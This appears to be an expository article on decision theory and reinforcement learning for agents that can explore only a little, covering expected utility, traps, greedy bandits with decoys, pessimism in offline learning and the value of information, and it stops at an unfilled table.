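# Decision theory for autonomous agents that can explore only a little

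## Expected utility and learning from one's own actions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose among actions when it cannot be sure of their outcomes. In the classical theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The agent should also revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

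Expected utility theory runs into difficulty when an agent's evidence depends on its own actions. An agent acting alone sees the results of the actions it takes but learns little about the others. If it avoids an action because it wrongly believes the action is bad, it may never see evidence that corrects the mistake. It could try the action to find out, but some actions do irreparable damage. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers disagree about how an agent should decide when it can risk few or no such trials.

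### States, acts and consequences

Savage built his theory from three sets. A state is a description of the world complete enough to settle what every act would lead to. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) suggests thinking of it as a bet on the state of the world. If P(s) is the agent's probability for state s, and u is a number for how much the agent wants a consequence, the expected utility of an act f is

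EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

A courier can reach a depot by a main road or a shortcut. The main road always has a utility of 0.5. The shortcut runs through a gate that is either always open or always shut, and its utility is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. The courier assigns a probability of 0.3 to the gate being open. The shortcut's expected utility is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so she takes the main road.

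*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) explains Savage's proof that anyone whose choices among bets satisfy certain consistency axioms will behave as though maximizing expected utility under some utility function and some set of probabilities. Savage did not assume that people have these numbers in their heads. The probabilities are subjective, so two consistent people can hold very different ones, and the axioms do not require them to be accurate. For example, a courier who assigns a probability of 0.3 to a gate being open, when it is open, has not violated any of the axioms.

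Bayes' rule governs how the numbers move. The agent's probability for a hypothesis H before it sees some evidence E is its prior, P(H), and its probability afterwards is its posterior:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

Suppose the courier hears traffic beyond the gate. She would hear it on 80% of days if the gate were open and on 20% if it were shut, so her posterior probability that the gate is open is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.63. The expected utility of the shortcut is now also about 0.63, so she should switch to the shortcut.

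### Savage's small worlds

Savage thought his theory suited only some decisions. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore quotes the two proverbs Savage used to explain the limit, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, an agent can always look before it leaps. It can list every state and every piece of news it might receive, and work out beforehand what it would believe and do in each case. In a large world, it can't work out some of this until the situation arises. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory in a large world.

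Binmore traces this restriction to Savage's view of where priors come from. A person starts with gut feelings, asks what she would believe if she learned various things, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. She then has some reason to rely on the resulting prior. Savage revised his own judgments this way when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of choice problems were inconsistent. But the process requires a person to consider every possibility from the start. If something happens whose implications she never examined, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to reconsider, and she may change her mind in a way that Bayes' rule would not have produced.

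Any model that a real agent can compute with is a small world, so the restriction matters in practice. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) asks what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best act in a larger one. Laskey (1992) raises the same problem in *The Bounded Bayesian* for autonomous agents with limited computing power. The formal arguments for decision theory assume that the agent's beliefs cohere over the whole "grand world", so using the theory on a simplified piece of it needs a separate justification.

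### Choosing again and again

The courier chooses every day, and what she learns on Monday can inform her choice on Tuesday. Leike (2016) gives a general account of such repeated choices in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which Leike assumes is between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

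A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment is a function that assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. It may be complex, change over time, or hide most of its workings from the agent. In Savage's terms, an environment is roughly a state and a policy is roughly an act, so the agent is choosing a whole plan rather than a single action.

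An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, which would make plans impossible to compare. Theorists therefore usually discount later rewards, giving them smaller weights so that the weights have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting, a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9, about 95% of the total weight falls on the next 29 steps, so the agent has little reason to care about anything later. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward divided by the total weight still to come, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

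A Bayesian agent in this setting has a class of candidate environments and a prior weight for each. After a history h, the weight of a candidate ν becomes

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to what the agent saw, given the actions it took, and ξ(h) is the average of that probability over all candidates, weighted by the prior. The problem is realizable if the true environment is among the candidates. Leike considers this a weak assumption when the class is large enough, for instance when it includes every environment that a computer could simulate. A prior that gives the true environment no probability is misspecified, and no amount of evidence will lead Bayes' rule to it.

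### Predicting and acting

Some agents observe events without influencing them. A weather forecaster, for example, has no effect on the rain, and each day's weather tests all her hypotheses at once, including the ones she thinks unlikely. Laskey proves that if one of the forecaster's models generates the data, and her prior gives that model positive weight, then with probability 1 her forecasts converge to the true probabilities. She may never find out which model is true, but any rival that keeps a positive weight in the long run must end up making the same forecasts as the true one.

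The guarantee also holds for very large classes of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a result for a forecaster who weighs every sequence a computer could produce. If a deterministic program generates the true sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints that sequence.

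Suppose the courier considers only that day's payoff each morning. She takes the main road and receives 0.5. Both of her hypotheses gave that result probability 1, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1 × 0.3 / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3, the same as her prior. After a thousand days on the main road, her posterior is still 0.3. She has predicted every payoff correctly and applied the rule without error, but if the gate is open, she has missed out on 500 units of reward.

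Leike proves a general theorem that covers her case. Let μ be the true environment and π any policy, and suppose the problem is realizable. As the agent follows π, the value it expects from π converges, with probability 1, to π's true value in μ. This holds because the agent's history under a given policy is a random sequence, so the result about passive forecasting applies to it. The theorem covers only the history the agent generates by following π. A second policy may have a higher true value than π even though the agent rates it lower. The agent then has no reason to follow the second policy, and so it gets no evidence that the rating is wrong. This is called on-policy learning, because the agent learns the value of the policy it follows but may learn nothing about other policies. *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that the agent's model need not converge to the truth, and that the agent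 might never learn to predict the value of the best policy.

The courier is a greedy agent, one that always takes the action that looks best now and never explores on purpose. A courier who thought about the coming months might well try the gate, but planning ahead does not always help. Leike and Hutter examined AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and plans over its whole discounted future. They constructed a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. It favours an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations for as long as the agent obeys the policy, and that gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. While the agent obeys, its observations fit both equally well, so the ratio stays at ten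 to one. Departing can then be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent will obey as long as its ordinary expectations put the value of obedience above 0.1.

In this example the prior leaves out no environment, the problem is realizable, and the theorem on on-policy learning holds. The agent still keeps its bias, because it could get evidence against the bias only by taking an action that it has decided never to take. The construction is artificial, and Leike and Hutter do not suggest that anyone would choose such a prior deliberately, but it shows that Bayesian reasoning alone cannot guarantee that the agent will discover that its bias is wrong.

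### Exploration, regret and learnability

Exploration means taking an action to learn from it, even though its expected utility now is lower than that of another action. If the courier tries the shortcut once, she gives up 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in expectation that day, but she settles the question of the gate for good. Leike observes that an agent that explores enough takes every action some of the time, so on-policy learning covers all of them.

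The usual measure of how well an agent handles this trade is regret, the amount by which it earns less than a stated comparison policy. In Leike's definition the comparison is with the best policy for the true environment, followed from the first step. The regret of policy π in environment μ over m steps is

R(π, μ, m) = max E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ | π, μ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the maximum runs over all policies π′. If the courier never tries the shortcut, her regret is m/2 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. If she tries it on the first day and keeps to the better road from then on, her regret is 0 when the gate is open and 1/2 when it is shut, however long she goes on working.

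Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A class of environments is learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret in every one of them. The courier's two possible worlds form a learnable class, and one trial is enough. Bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among k slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, also form a learnable class. Their worst-case regret over m rounds grows in proportion to √(km), so the average loss per round goes to zero.

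*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) applies the courier's payoffs to a learner that must choose once, without any trial, after seeing only the records of someone who always took the safe action. If the learner picks the untried action with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)/2 when that action pays 1 and p/2 when it pays 0. The larger of these is at least 1/4 for any p. A learner that copies the records always takes the safe action, so its regret is 1/2 if the untried action pays 1. A single trial beforehand would reduce the regret of the final choice to zero.

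### Heaven or Hell

All this assumes that the agent can still use what it learns from a trial. A trap is an outcome from which no later action can recover the lost reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as a state after which regret must grow at least linearly with time.

The simplest example, which Leike takes from a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has two worlds and two actions, α and β. In World 1, α leads to Hell, where every reward is 0 forever, and β leads to Heaven, where every reward is 1 forever. In World 2, the outcomes are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, and after that move, no action makes any difference. The regret over m steps is as follows.

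| First move | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α | m | 0 |
| β | 0 | m |
| α with probability p, otherwise β | pm | (1 − p)m |

The last row covers every possible policy, since only the first move counts. Its two entries add up to m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more. Every policy therefore has an expected loss of at least half the maximum in at least one world. Choosing the first move by a coin toss makes the expected loss exactly half in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case loss any policy can achieve. Discounting does not change these proportions, because the rewards are all 0 or all 1.

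So these two worlds do not form a learnable class, and neither does any larger class that contains them. The theory's aim of learnability therefore conflicts with its aim of making it plausible that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. The second aim requires a very broad class, such as all computable environments, which includes both mirrored worlds.

Unlike the courier, the agent here learns from its first move which world it is in. An agent in Hell will predict its future rewards perfectly, but it can't use anything it has learned to improve them.

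A prior over the two worlds helps only as far as the prior is good. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that if the two actions are equally likely to be right, no algorithm can have an expected regret below half the number of steps, even if it knows the whole structure of the problem. An agent that gives probability 0.9 to World 1 should choose β and expects to lose only a tenth of the maximum, though its actual loss will be either zero or the maximum.

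Most of the mathematical literature rules this problem out by assumption. One standard assumption is ergodicity, which *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes as the ability to reach every state from every other, so that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) instead uses recoverability, which compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy all along. The gap between their prospects at the time of the switch must shrink to zero as the switch comes later. In Heaven or Hell, the gap stays at 1 however late the switch comes.

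Another option is to change the performance standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap therefore counts as acting optimally, since the best policy from there would do just as badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that such standards are unsuited to high-stakes work because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. That seems right for any agent whose losses matter to someone. Regret measured from the first step at least includes the loss from entering the trap.

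Plaut and colleagues sort the existing guarantees by what they add to escape the Heaven or Hell problem: recoverable errors, prior knowledge, or outside help. The wider disagreement about how an agent should decide also depends on whether the agent can trust its prior, undo its mistakes, and learn from something other than its own trials. If the 0.9 above rests on good evidence, choosing β is plainly sensible and the worst case should not deter the agent, but a made-up 0.9 justifies very little. The courier who finds the gate shut has wasted only one trip, so she can explore more freely than an agent facing Hell. If a mentor, meaning a supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do, already knows where α leads, the agent can solve the hardest problem in this section by asking one question.

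## When existing knowledge can replace exploration

An agent that already knows enough may be able to skip experiments and still do well by acting greedily, which means always choosing the action it currently expects to be best. It may know how the payoffs of its actions are related, or have records of what happened when others acted. A language model also has what it learned from its training text.

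There are practical reasons to hope that existing knowledge can replace exploration. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that when a service experiments on its users, the current user bears the risk and later users get most of the benefit. Exploration also makes software harder to build, and sometimes nobody can require it. For example, an online shop can't force its customers to try new products and review them.

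### How a greedy agent gets stuck

The classic example of a greedy agent failing is a bandit problem with two options, called arms. Each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has pulled each arm once, and by bad luck the better arm gave 0 and the worse arm gave 1. A greedy agent pulls the arm with the higher average, which is the worse arm. That arm's average can fall but never reach 0, because it always includes the first reward of 1. The better arm's average stays at 0 while it goes unpulled, so the agent never returns to it.

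If the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The agent then loses an expected 0.3 per round. Its overall expected regret is therefore at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per round, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Starting with more data makes the accident less likely but does not rule it out. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) cite earlier proofs that such failures remain substantially probable even after many initial samples, and that modest optimism or pessimism does not prevent them. They model a succession of people, such as shoppers who read all earlier reviews. Each person makes a fixed number of choices between two arms, with a small penalty per pull, and plans them in the way she judges optimal, so she may experiment early in her turn to do better later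 in it. Each explores as much as is worthwhile for her, but together they explore too little. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, however long the turns are, there is a positive probability that people give up on the better arm after finitely many pulls.

### Decoys

In these examples, the agent learns nothing about one arm by pulling the other. Many real problems have more structure. For example, a shop that sees how many people buy at one price learns something about demand at nearby prices. Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when such structure is enough for a greedy agent to succeed.

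The agent has a finite list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a mean payoff to every arm. The true function is on the list, so the problem is realizable. After some initial samples, the agent repeatedly finds the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on the data so far and pulls the arm with the highest mean payoff under that candidate.

The danger comes from what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a candidate that ranks a suboptimal arm first but gives the correct mean payoff for it. An agent that believes the decoy will pull that arm, receive the payoffs it expected, and have no reason to change its belief. A problem without decoys is self-identifiable, which means that knowing any suboptimal arm's mean payoff would be enough to prove that the arm is suboptimal. If the gate is open, the courier's problem is not self-identifiable, because the world with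 a shut gate is a decoy.

Suppose that two arms have true means of 0.5 and 0.8, and that the only other candidate has means of 0.5 and 0.3. The other candidate is a decoy because its best arm is the first one, and it has the correct mean for that arm. Only pulls of the second arm can distinguish the candidates. If the agent's single initial sample of that arm falls below 0.55, the decoy fits better, and the agent will pull the first arm forever. When payoffs have normally distributed noise with variance 1, as the theorem below assumes, this happens with probability of about 0.40. The expected loss is then about 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per round.

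Now suppose the agent knows that the two means add up to 1.3. The decoy's means add up to 0.8, so the agent can rule it out. Any remaining candidate that gives the first arm a mean of 0.5 must give the second a mean of 0.8. If the agent pulls the first arm for long enough, that arm's average reward will approach 0.5, and the agent will work out that the second arm is better without pulling it.

The main theorem has two halves. Let K be the number of arms and Γ the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true function and another candidate. If the problem is self-identifiable, the expected regret of the greedy agent after t rounds is at most

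T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t),

where T₀ is the number of initial rounds, so regret is sublinear.

To see why, suppose the agent has pulled a suboptimal arm somewhat more than K/Γ² times. With high probability, the arm's average payoff is within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any candidate with a different mean for this arm differs from that average by at least Γ/2, and over so many pulls its squared errors add up to more than those of the true function on all the arms together. The agent therefore chooses a candidate with the correct mean for this arm. Since there are no decoys, every such candidate ranks some other arm higher, and the agent stops pulling this one.

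The second half is that if a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, the agent has a positive probability of pulling the decoy's favourite arm in every later round. The decoy fits the data best in every round if the initial samples of the other arms all land close to the values it predicts and the running average of its favourite arm stays close to that arm's true mean forever. These two events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has positive probability, so the probability of both is also positive.

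The proof guarantees only that this probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now the decoy's smallest difference from the other candidates. With ten arms and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the guaranteed probability is extremely small. The actual probability may be much larger, as in the example with 0.40. The theorem shows that a greedy agent's expected loss per round never goes to zero, but it does not show that the agent will usually fail, or fail soon.

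The positive half of the result also gives little reason to prefer greedy algorithms over others. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it stops pulling an arm once the data have established the arm's mean and shown it to be suboptimal. Almost any sensible method meets this condition.

### Which problems have decoys

Most standard structures have decoys. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its mean payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown and are the same for every arm. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The arm (1, 1) is best and pays 0.8, while the arm (1, −1) pays 0.4. If the weights were 0.3 and −0.1, the arm (1, −1) would still pay 0.4, but it would be the best arm because (1, 1) would pay only 0.2. These weights are therefore a decoy. Slivkins and colleagues use this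 construction, which reverses the sign of the smallest weight, to show that almost all linear bandits have decoys.

The same is true of Lipschitz bandits, in which the agent knows only a limit on how much payoffs can differ between similar arms. One can build a decoy by choosing a suboptimal arm with a positive payoff and supposing that payoffs peak there and fall in every direction. It is also true of bandits whose payoffs follow a quadratic curve, since one can slide the curve until its peak sits at another point of the true curve. All these results are for versions with finitely many arms and candidates. For infinitely many candidates, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result that requires the decoy to lie some distance inside the class.

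Greedy agents are more likely to do well in contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information about the arms before each choice. Suppose the courier gets a traffic score and a weather score for each road every morning. A road's payoff is a weighted sum of its two scores, and the unknown weights are the same for all roads. On Monday the main road scores (1, 1) and its payoff is 0.7. On Tuesday it scores (1, 0) and its payoff is 0.5. The weights must be 0.5 and 0.2, so she can now predict the payoff of a shortcut she has never taken. If it scores (1, 0.5), its payoff will be 0.6.

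Slivkins and colleagues prove that linear contextual bandits have no decoys if each arm's scores vary independently of the other arms' scores and in enough directions to determine all the weights. Small variations are enough, but learning is then slower. In earlier work on scores with random noise of standard deviation σ, the bound on regret over T rounds is proportional to √T/σ. The result fails if some weight matters only for an arm that the agent avoids. For example, if the shortcut's payoff also depends on a gate that the main road doesn't have, the agent can't learn the gate's weight by taking the main road, however much the traffic and weather vary there.

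Without the linear formula, a variety of contexts is not enough to replace exploration either. Almost all Lipschitz contextual bandits have decoys, because a payoff observed in one place puts only loose limits on payoffs far away. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for agents that do not explore apply only to linear rewards in stationary environments with a huge variety of contexts.

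*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds another case where greedy choice works. Its agent pays a penalty, known as KL regularization, for moving away from a reference policy that chooses partly at random. When the penalty is strong, the policy stays random enough to keep trying different actions, and the agent's regret grows only as a power of log t. The benefit fades as the penalty weakens. This approach is safe only where random trials are safe, because the agent sometimes takes untested actions, and one of them may lead to a trap. The courier with the two scores avoids that risk because it learns about the shortcut without taking it.

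### Learning from records

Records of past decisions can also replace exploration, since somebody else has already run the trials. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) motivates this approach with environments that include patients, students or customers, where there is often no accurate simulator to practise on and an algorithm's early mistakes hurt real people. An organisation can collect records from its normal operations without changing how it makes decisions.

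The records come from whoever acted at the time, following what is called the logging policy. They are more useful for judging a new policy when they have good coverage, which is roughly how often they contain what the new policy would do. If the logging policy never took some action, no number of records will contain direct evidence about it.

One way to evaluate a new policy is to reweight each recorded sequence of actions by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy than under the logging policy. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but it can require enormous amounts of data. Jiang and Xie give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions in a situation that never changes, with a logging policy that picks at random. Over 20 steps, only about one record in a million (2²⁰) matches a policy that always takes the first action, even though a modest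 number of records is enough to estimate that action's average reward.

Methods that estimate the value of each action in each state avoid this problem. They need the records to cover the states and actions the new policy would reach, rather than whole sequences. Coverage is measured by C, the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the new policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the records. In this example C is 2, and the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n) as the number of records n grows.

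Such methods need more knowledge than one might expect. A common one starts with a guess at the long-run value of every action. From some class of functions, it then picks the one that best fits the immediate reward plus the discounted future value predicted by the previous guess. That function becomes the new guess, and the process repeats. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 theorem by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that the guesses can diverge even with infinite data and a class that contains the right answer. The function needed at an intermediate step may lie outside the class, and using the best available substitute may make the next guess less accurate.

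The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that an exact update of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this condition, because the class must then also contain the update of each new function. So it is not enough for the problem to be realizable.

### Choosing by the lower bound

A greedy choice can go wrong even when the records cover the best action well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If the records contain many pulls of the best arm and a single pull of each of ten others, the probability that at least one of the ten gave 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. An arm that gave 1 on its only pull has the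 highest average in the records, so a greedy agent will choose such an arm and lose an average of 0.25 per round.

More records do not always help. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for every number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the logging policy chooses the best arm at least 90% of the time and the greedy choice still loses nearly 0.3 on average.

The standard solution is pessimism. The agent works out a lower confidence bound for each arm, a figure that the arm's true mean probably exceeds, and chooses the arm with the highest bound. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives the bound

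average − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of times the arm appears in the records and δ is the accepted probability of error, here 0.05.

Suppose that the records contain 1,000 pulls of arm A with an average of 0.6, and one pull of arm B, which paid 1.

| | Pulls | Average | Amount subtracted | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 0 |

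B's calculated lower bound is negative, but payoffs can't be, so the table shows 0. A greedy agent chooses B and a pessimistic one chooses A. If B had returned 1 on each of eight pulls, its lower bound would be about 0.57 and the pessimistic agent would choose B.

Choosing the arm with the highest lower bound works because of a short argument that Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) regard as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Each arm's lower bound is its average minus an amount b, which differs between arms. Suppose every arm's true mean is within b of its average. Then the chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound. The best arm's lower bound is at most 2b below its true mean, so the agent loses at most twice the best arm's b. This limit is about 0.08 if A is the best arm, but 2.4 if B is,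 which guarantees nothing because it is more than the agent could lose.

Poor data on inferior arms therefore no longer matter. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the records cover the best arm with a number C*, which for a bandit is 1 divided by that arm's share of the logging policy's choices. Up to logarithmic factors, the pessimist's expected loss is at most on the order of √(C*/N), where N is now the total number of records. The same kind of guarantee holds relative to any other policy that the records cover, so the pessimist does nearly as well as the best of the well-covered policies.

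Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the corresponding theorem for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that is large where the records are thin. If the penalties are at least as large as all the estimation errors, the loss of the resulting policy is at most

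2 · E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)],

where H is the number of steps and the expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. Thin records do no harm elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues assume only that the records came from the same environment where the agent will act. They don't need to assume good coverage, because poor coverage just makes their bound on the loss larger. They separate loss caused by spurious correlation from loss caused by intrinsic uncertainty. Spurious correlation makes an action look good because its few records happened to be lucky, and pessimism removes this source of loss. Intrinsic uncertainty arises when the records contain too little information about the optimal policy, and no algorithm can remove it. For environments with a certain linear structure, they show that their bound is the best possible up to factors that depend on the number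 of features and steps.

Pessimism has since become a standard principle of the field. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to methods that first estimate a model of the environment and to methods that learn values directly, which generally use the data less efficiently.

### The limits of pessimism

Whether an agent should choose A or B depends on its prior. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1, and a Bayesian agent began by considering every possible mean for B equally likely. After one payoff of 1, its expected payoff from B is 2/3, against about 0.6 from A. Under expected utility theory, it should pick B even if it will choose only once. An agent that expected untested arms to be poor might instead begin with a Beta(1, 4) prior for B, which has a mean of 0.2. After the same payoff, its expected payoff from B is only 1/3, so it should pick A.

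*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls the lower-bound rule "inherently unsuitable" for minimizing Bayesian regret, which measures the agent's loss under its own posterior. The paper constructs a class of problems in which a simple greedy rule does far better. The lower-bound rule ignores any prior information about B, so it makes most sense for an agent whose prior is based on little evidence.

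Xiao and colleagues show that greedy and optimistic rules can protect against the worst case about as well as pessimistic ones. They study rules that add α/√n to each arm's average, where n is the arm's number of records. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when it is zero, and optimistic when it is positive. Within a moderate range of α, all these rules have the best possible worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors. The arm with the fewest records determines the worst case, and no rule can make up for the missing data. Any rule that does very well on one problem also does far worse than necessary on another.

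Pessimism does well when the arms with plenty of records include a good one, while optimism does well when they include all the bad ones, because the agent can then rule those out and pick something else. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 arms. They also give a reason to think that the conditions favoring pessimism are more common. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each, pessimism has the better guarantee with probability at least 251/252.

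Real records are rarely random in this way. Competent people will have tried good options often, which helps the pessimist. But if a company always avoided its best option because of a mistaken belief, its records will lead a pessimistic successor to avoid that option too. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even if their true value is high.

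If the people who left the records were very competent, the agent may do better to ignore the payoffs and copy their most frequent choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the logging policy chooses the best arm more than half the time, the probability that the most frequently chosen arm is wrong falls exponentially with the number of records. The lower-bound rule can't match that rate without losing its guarantee for other kinds of records. But copying fails completely if the most popular arm is a bad one, and the agent may have no way to tell whether it is.

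The case for pessimism also weakens the longer the agent acts. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies an agent that starts with records and then makes T further choices, learning from each. If B's true mean is 0.9, a pessimist that keeps choosing A loses 0.3 each round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. More pulls of A only raise A's lower bound, so the agent has even less reason to try B. In general, the pessimist's worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. An optimist picks the arm with the highest upper bound, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(KT) once T is large. When T is small and the records cover the arms unevenly, the optimist may do worse than the logging policy, because it tries the least-known arms first and has no time to benefit from what it learns.

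Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses an exploration budget to switch between the safe and optimistic rules. It sets a benchmark slightly below the lower bound of the safest-looking arm. Each safe choice adds a small amount to the budget, and each optimistic choice adds or subtracts the difference between that arm's lower bound and the benchmark. The algorithm makes the optimistic choice only if the budget would stay positive after including what safe choices could add in the remaining rounds. Its regret is close to that of the better of the two rules, whether regret is measured against the best arm or the logging policy.

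In the example, the algorithm would stay with A if it had only one choice to make, but could test B if it had thousands. It could take that risk because a bad pull in a bandit problem loses at most one round's reward. If B might be a trap, no amount of reward saved up from safe choices would make up for the loss.

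## The case that expected utility already includes exploration

An orthodox Bayesian would say that pessimism, optimism and exploration budgets are unnecessary additions to expected utility theory. An agent that maximizes expected utility over its whole future already counts what it would gain later by learning something now, so it explores whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If it explores too little, it must have a short horizon, a bad prior, or too little computing power to plan properly.

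Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, state this view for the idealised agent AIXI, which has no separate rule for exploration. When an action is likely to reduce AIXI's uncertainty in a useful way, AIXI expects more reward later, so the action already counts as high-reward. AIXI doesn't seek novelty for its own sake, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

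### The value of information

Suppose an agent can take a known action that yields a utility of 0.5 each round or an action it has never tried. It believes there is a 10% chance that the untried action always yields 0.9 and a 90% chance that it always yields 0.2. Trying it once would reveal which.

The untried action's expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so trying it lowers the agent's expected payoff in the current round by 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23. Afterwards the agent will keep the new action if its payoff is 0.9 and go back to the old one otherwise. Its expected payoff in each later round is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, 0.04 more than if it had not tried the new action.

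This 0.04 is the value of the information for one round. In general, the value of information is the expected payoff of the agent's best choice with the information, minus that of its best choice without it. An ideal agent never puts a negative value on free information, because it can always ignore what it learns.

With n later rounds, trying has the higher expected utility if 0.04n is more than 0.23, so the agent should try if it has at least six later rounds. If the rounds go on forever and the agent discounts them geometrically by a factor γ, the weights of the later rounds add up to γ/(1 − γ), which replaces n. The agent should then try if γ is above about 0.85.

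This example illustrates the orthodox diagnoses. An agent that considers only the current round will never try the new action, however many rounds there are. An agent with a more pessimistic prior needs a longer horizon. If it gives the good case a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it needs 74 later rounds, and at 0.001 it needs 749. With a long enough horizon, an agent will try the new action unless it gives the good case a probability of zero.

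Computing power matters more when payoffs are noisy, because the agent must then plan what to do after every possible run of results. With two actions that each pay 0 or 1, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories of 20 rounds. Some problems have shortcuts. The statistician John Gittins showed in 1979 that when the arms of a bandit are independent, an agent can calculate one number for each arm and pull the arm with the highest. This number, the arm's Gittins index, is the guaranteed payoff per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the arm first, with the freedom to switch later. For the untried action, the index is 0.57 if γ is 0.9 and 0.45 if γ is 0.8. The agent with a γ of 0.9 should try the action and the agent with a γ of 0.8 should not, although both expect it to pay 0.27.

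### Adding a possible trap

Now suppose the untried action might also be a trap that ends all payoff, starting with the current round. The trap has probability q, the good case still has probability 0.1, and the poor case has the remaining 0.9 − q. Trying the action now lowers the expected payoff of the current round by 0.23 + 0.2q. In each later round, the agent still gains an expected 0.04 from the good case but loses an expected 0.5q from the trap.

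| Probability of a trap | Cost in the current round | Net gain per later round | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
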